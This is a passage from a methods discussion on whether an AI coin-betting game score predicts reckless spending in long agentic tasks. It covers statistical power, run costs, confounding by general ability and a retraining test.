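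The number of models matters more than the number of coin flips. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between game scores and behaviour elsewhere at the usual 5% significance level, and about 85 models if the correlation were 0.3. Models from the same company often share training methods and data, so 29 models from four companies would provide less evidence than 29 unrelated ones.

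Each long task would also need many runs. A model that goes broke in three of five runs could have a true rate of ruin anywhere from about 15% to 95%. With 50 runs and an observed rate of 20%, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points. One KellyBench season cost roughly $2,000 with GPT-5.4. At that price, 50 runs for each of 30 models would cost about $3 million, so shorter tasks or cheaper simulations would be necessary.

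General ability could produce a misleading result. A more capable model may calculate better stakes in the game and also make better forecasts, write better code and waste less money in a long task. Suppose the coin score has a correlation of 0.5 with survival in long tasks, and both have a correlation of 0.7 with general ability. After controlling for ability, the remaining correlation is

(0.5 − 0.7 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.7<sup>2</sup>) ≈ 0.02

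The coin score would then add almost nothing to an ordinary measure of ability. The researchers should measure ability with tests that involve no betting, and check whether adding the coin score improves predictions for models they left out of the analysis.

Researchers should also record why each agent ran out of money. An accidental purchase, a poor forecast or a reckless stake can empty an account, but the coin game is meant to predict only reckless stakes. If agents state their estimated chance of success before each large commitment, researchers can compare the amount committed with the amount that estimate would justify.

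A correlation would still not show that a model's attitude to risk caused both results. Retraining like that done by Ouyang and colleagues would allow a stronger test. Researchers could train copies of one model to stake less on coins, check that their other abilities had not changed, and then give the original and the copies the same long tasks. If the copies went broke less often on those tasks, the game and the tasks would depend on something in common. If they did not, the training would have changed only how they play the game.
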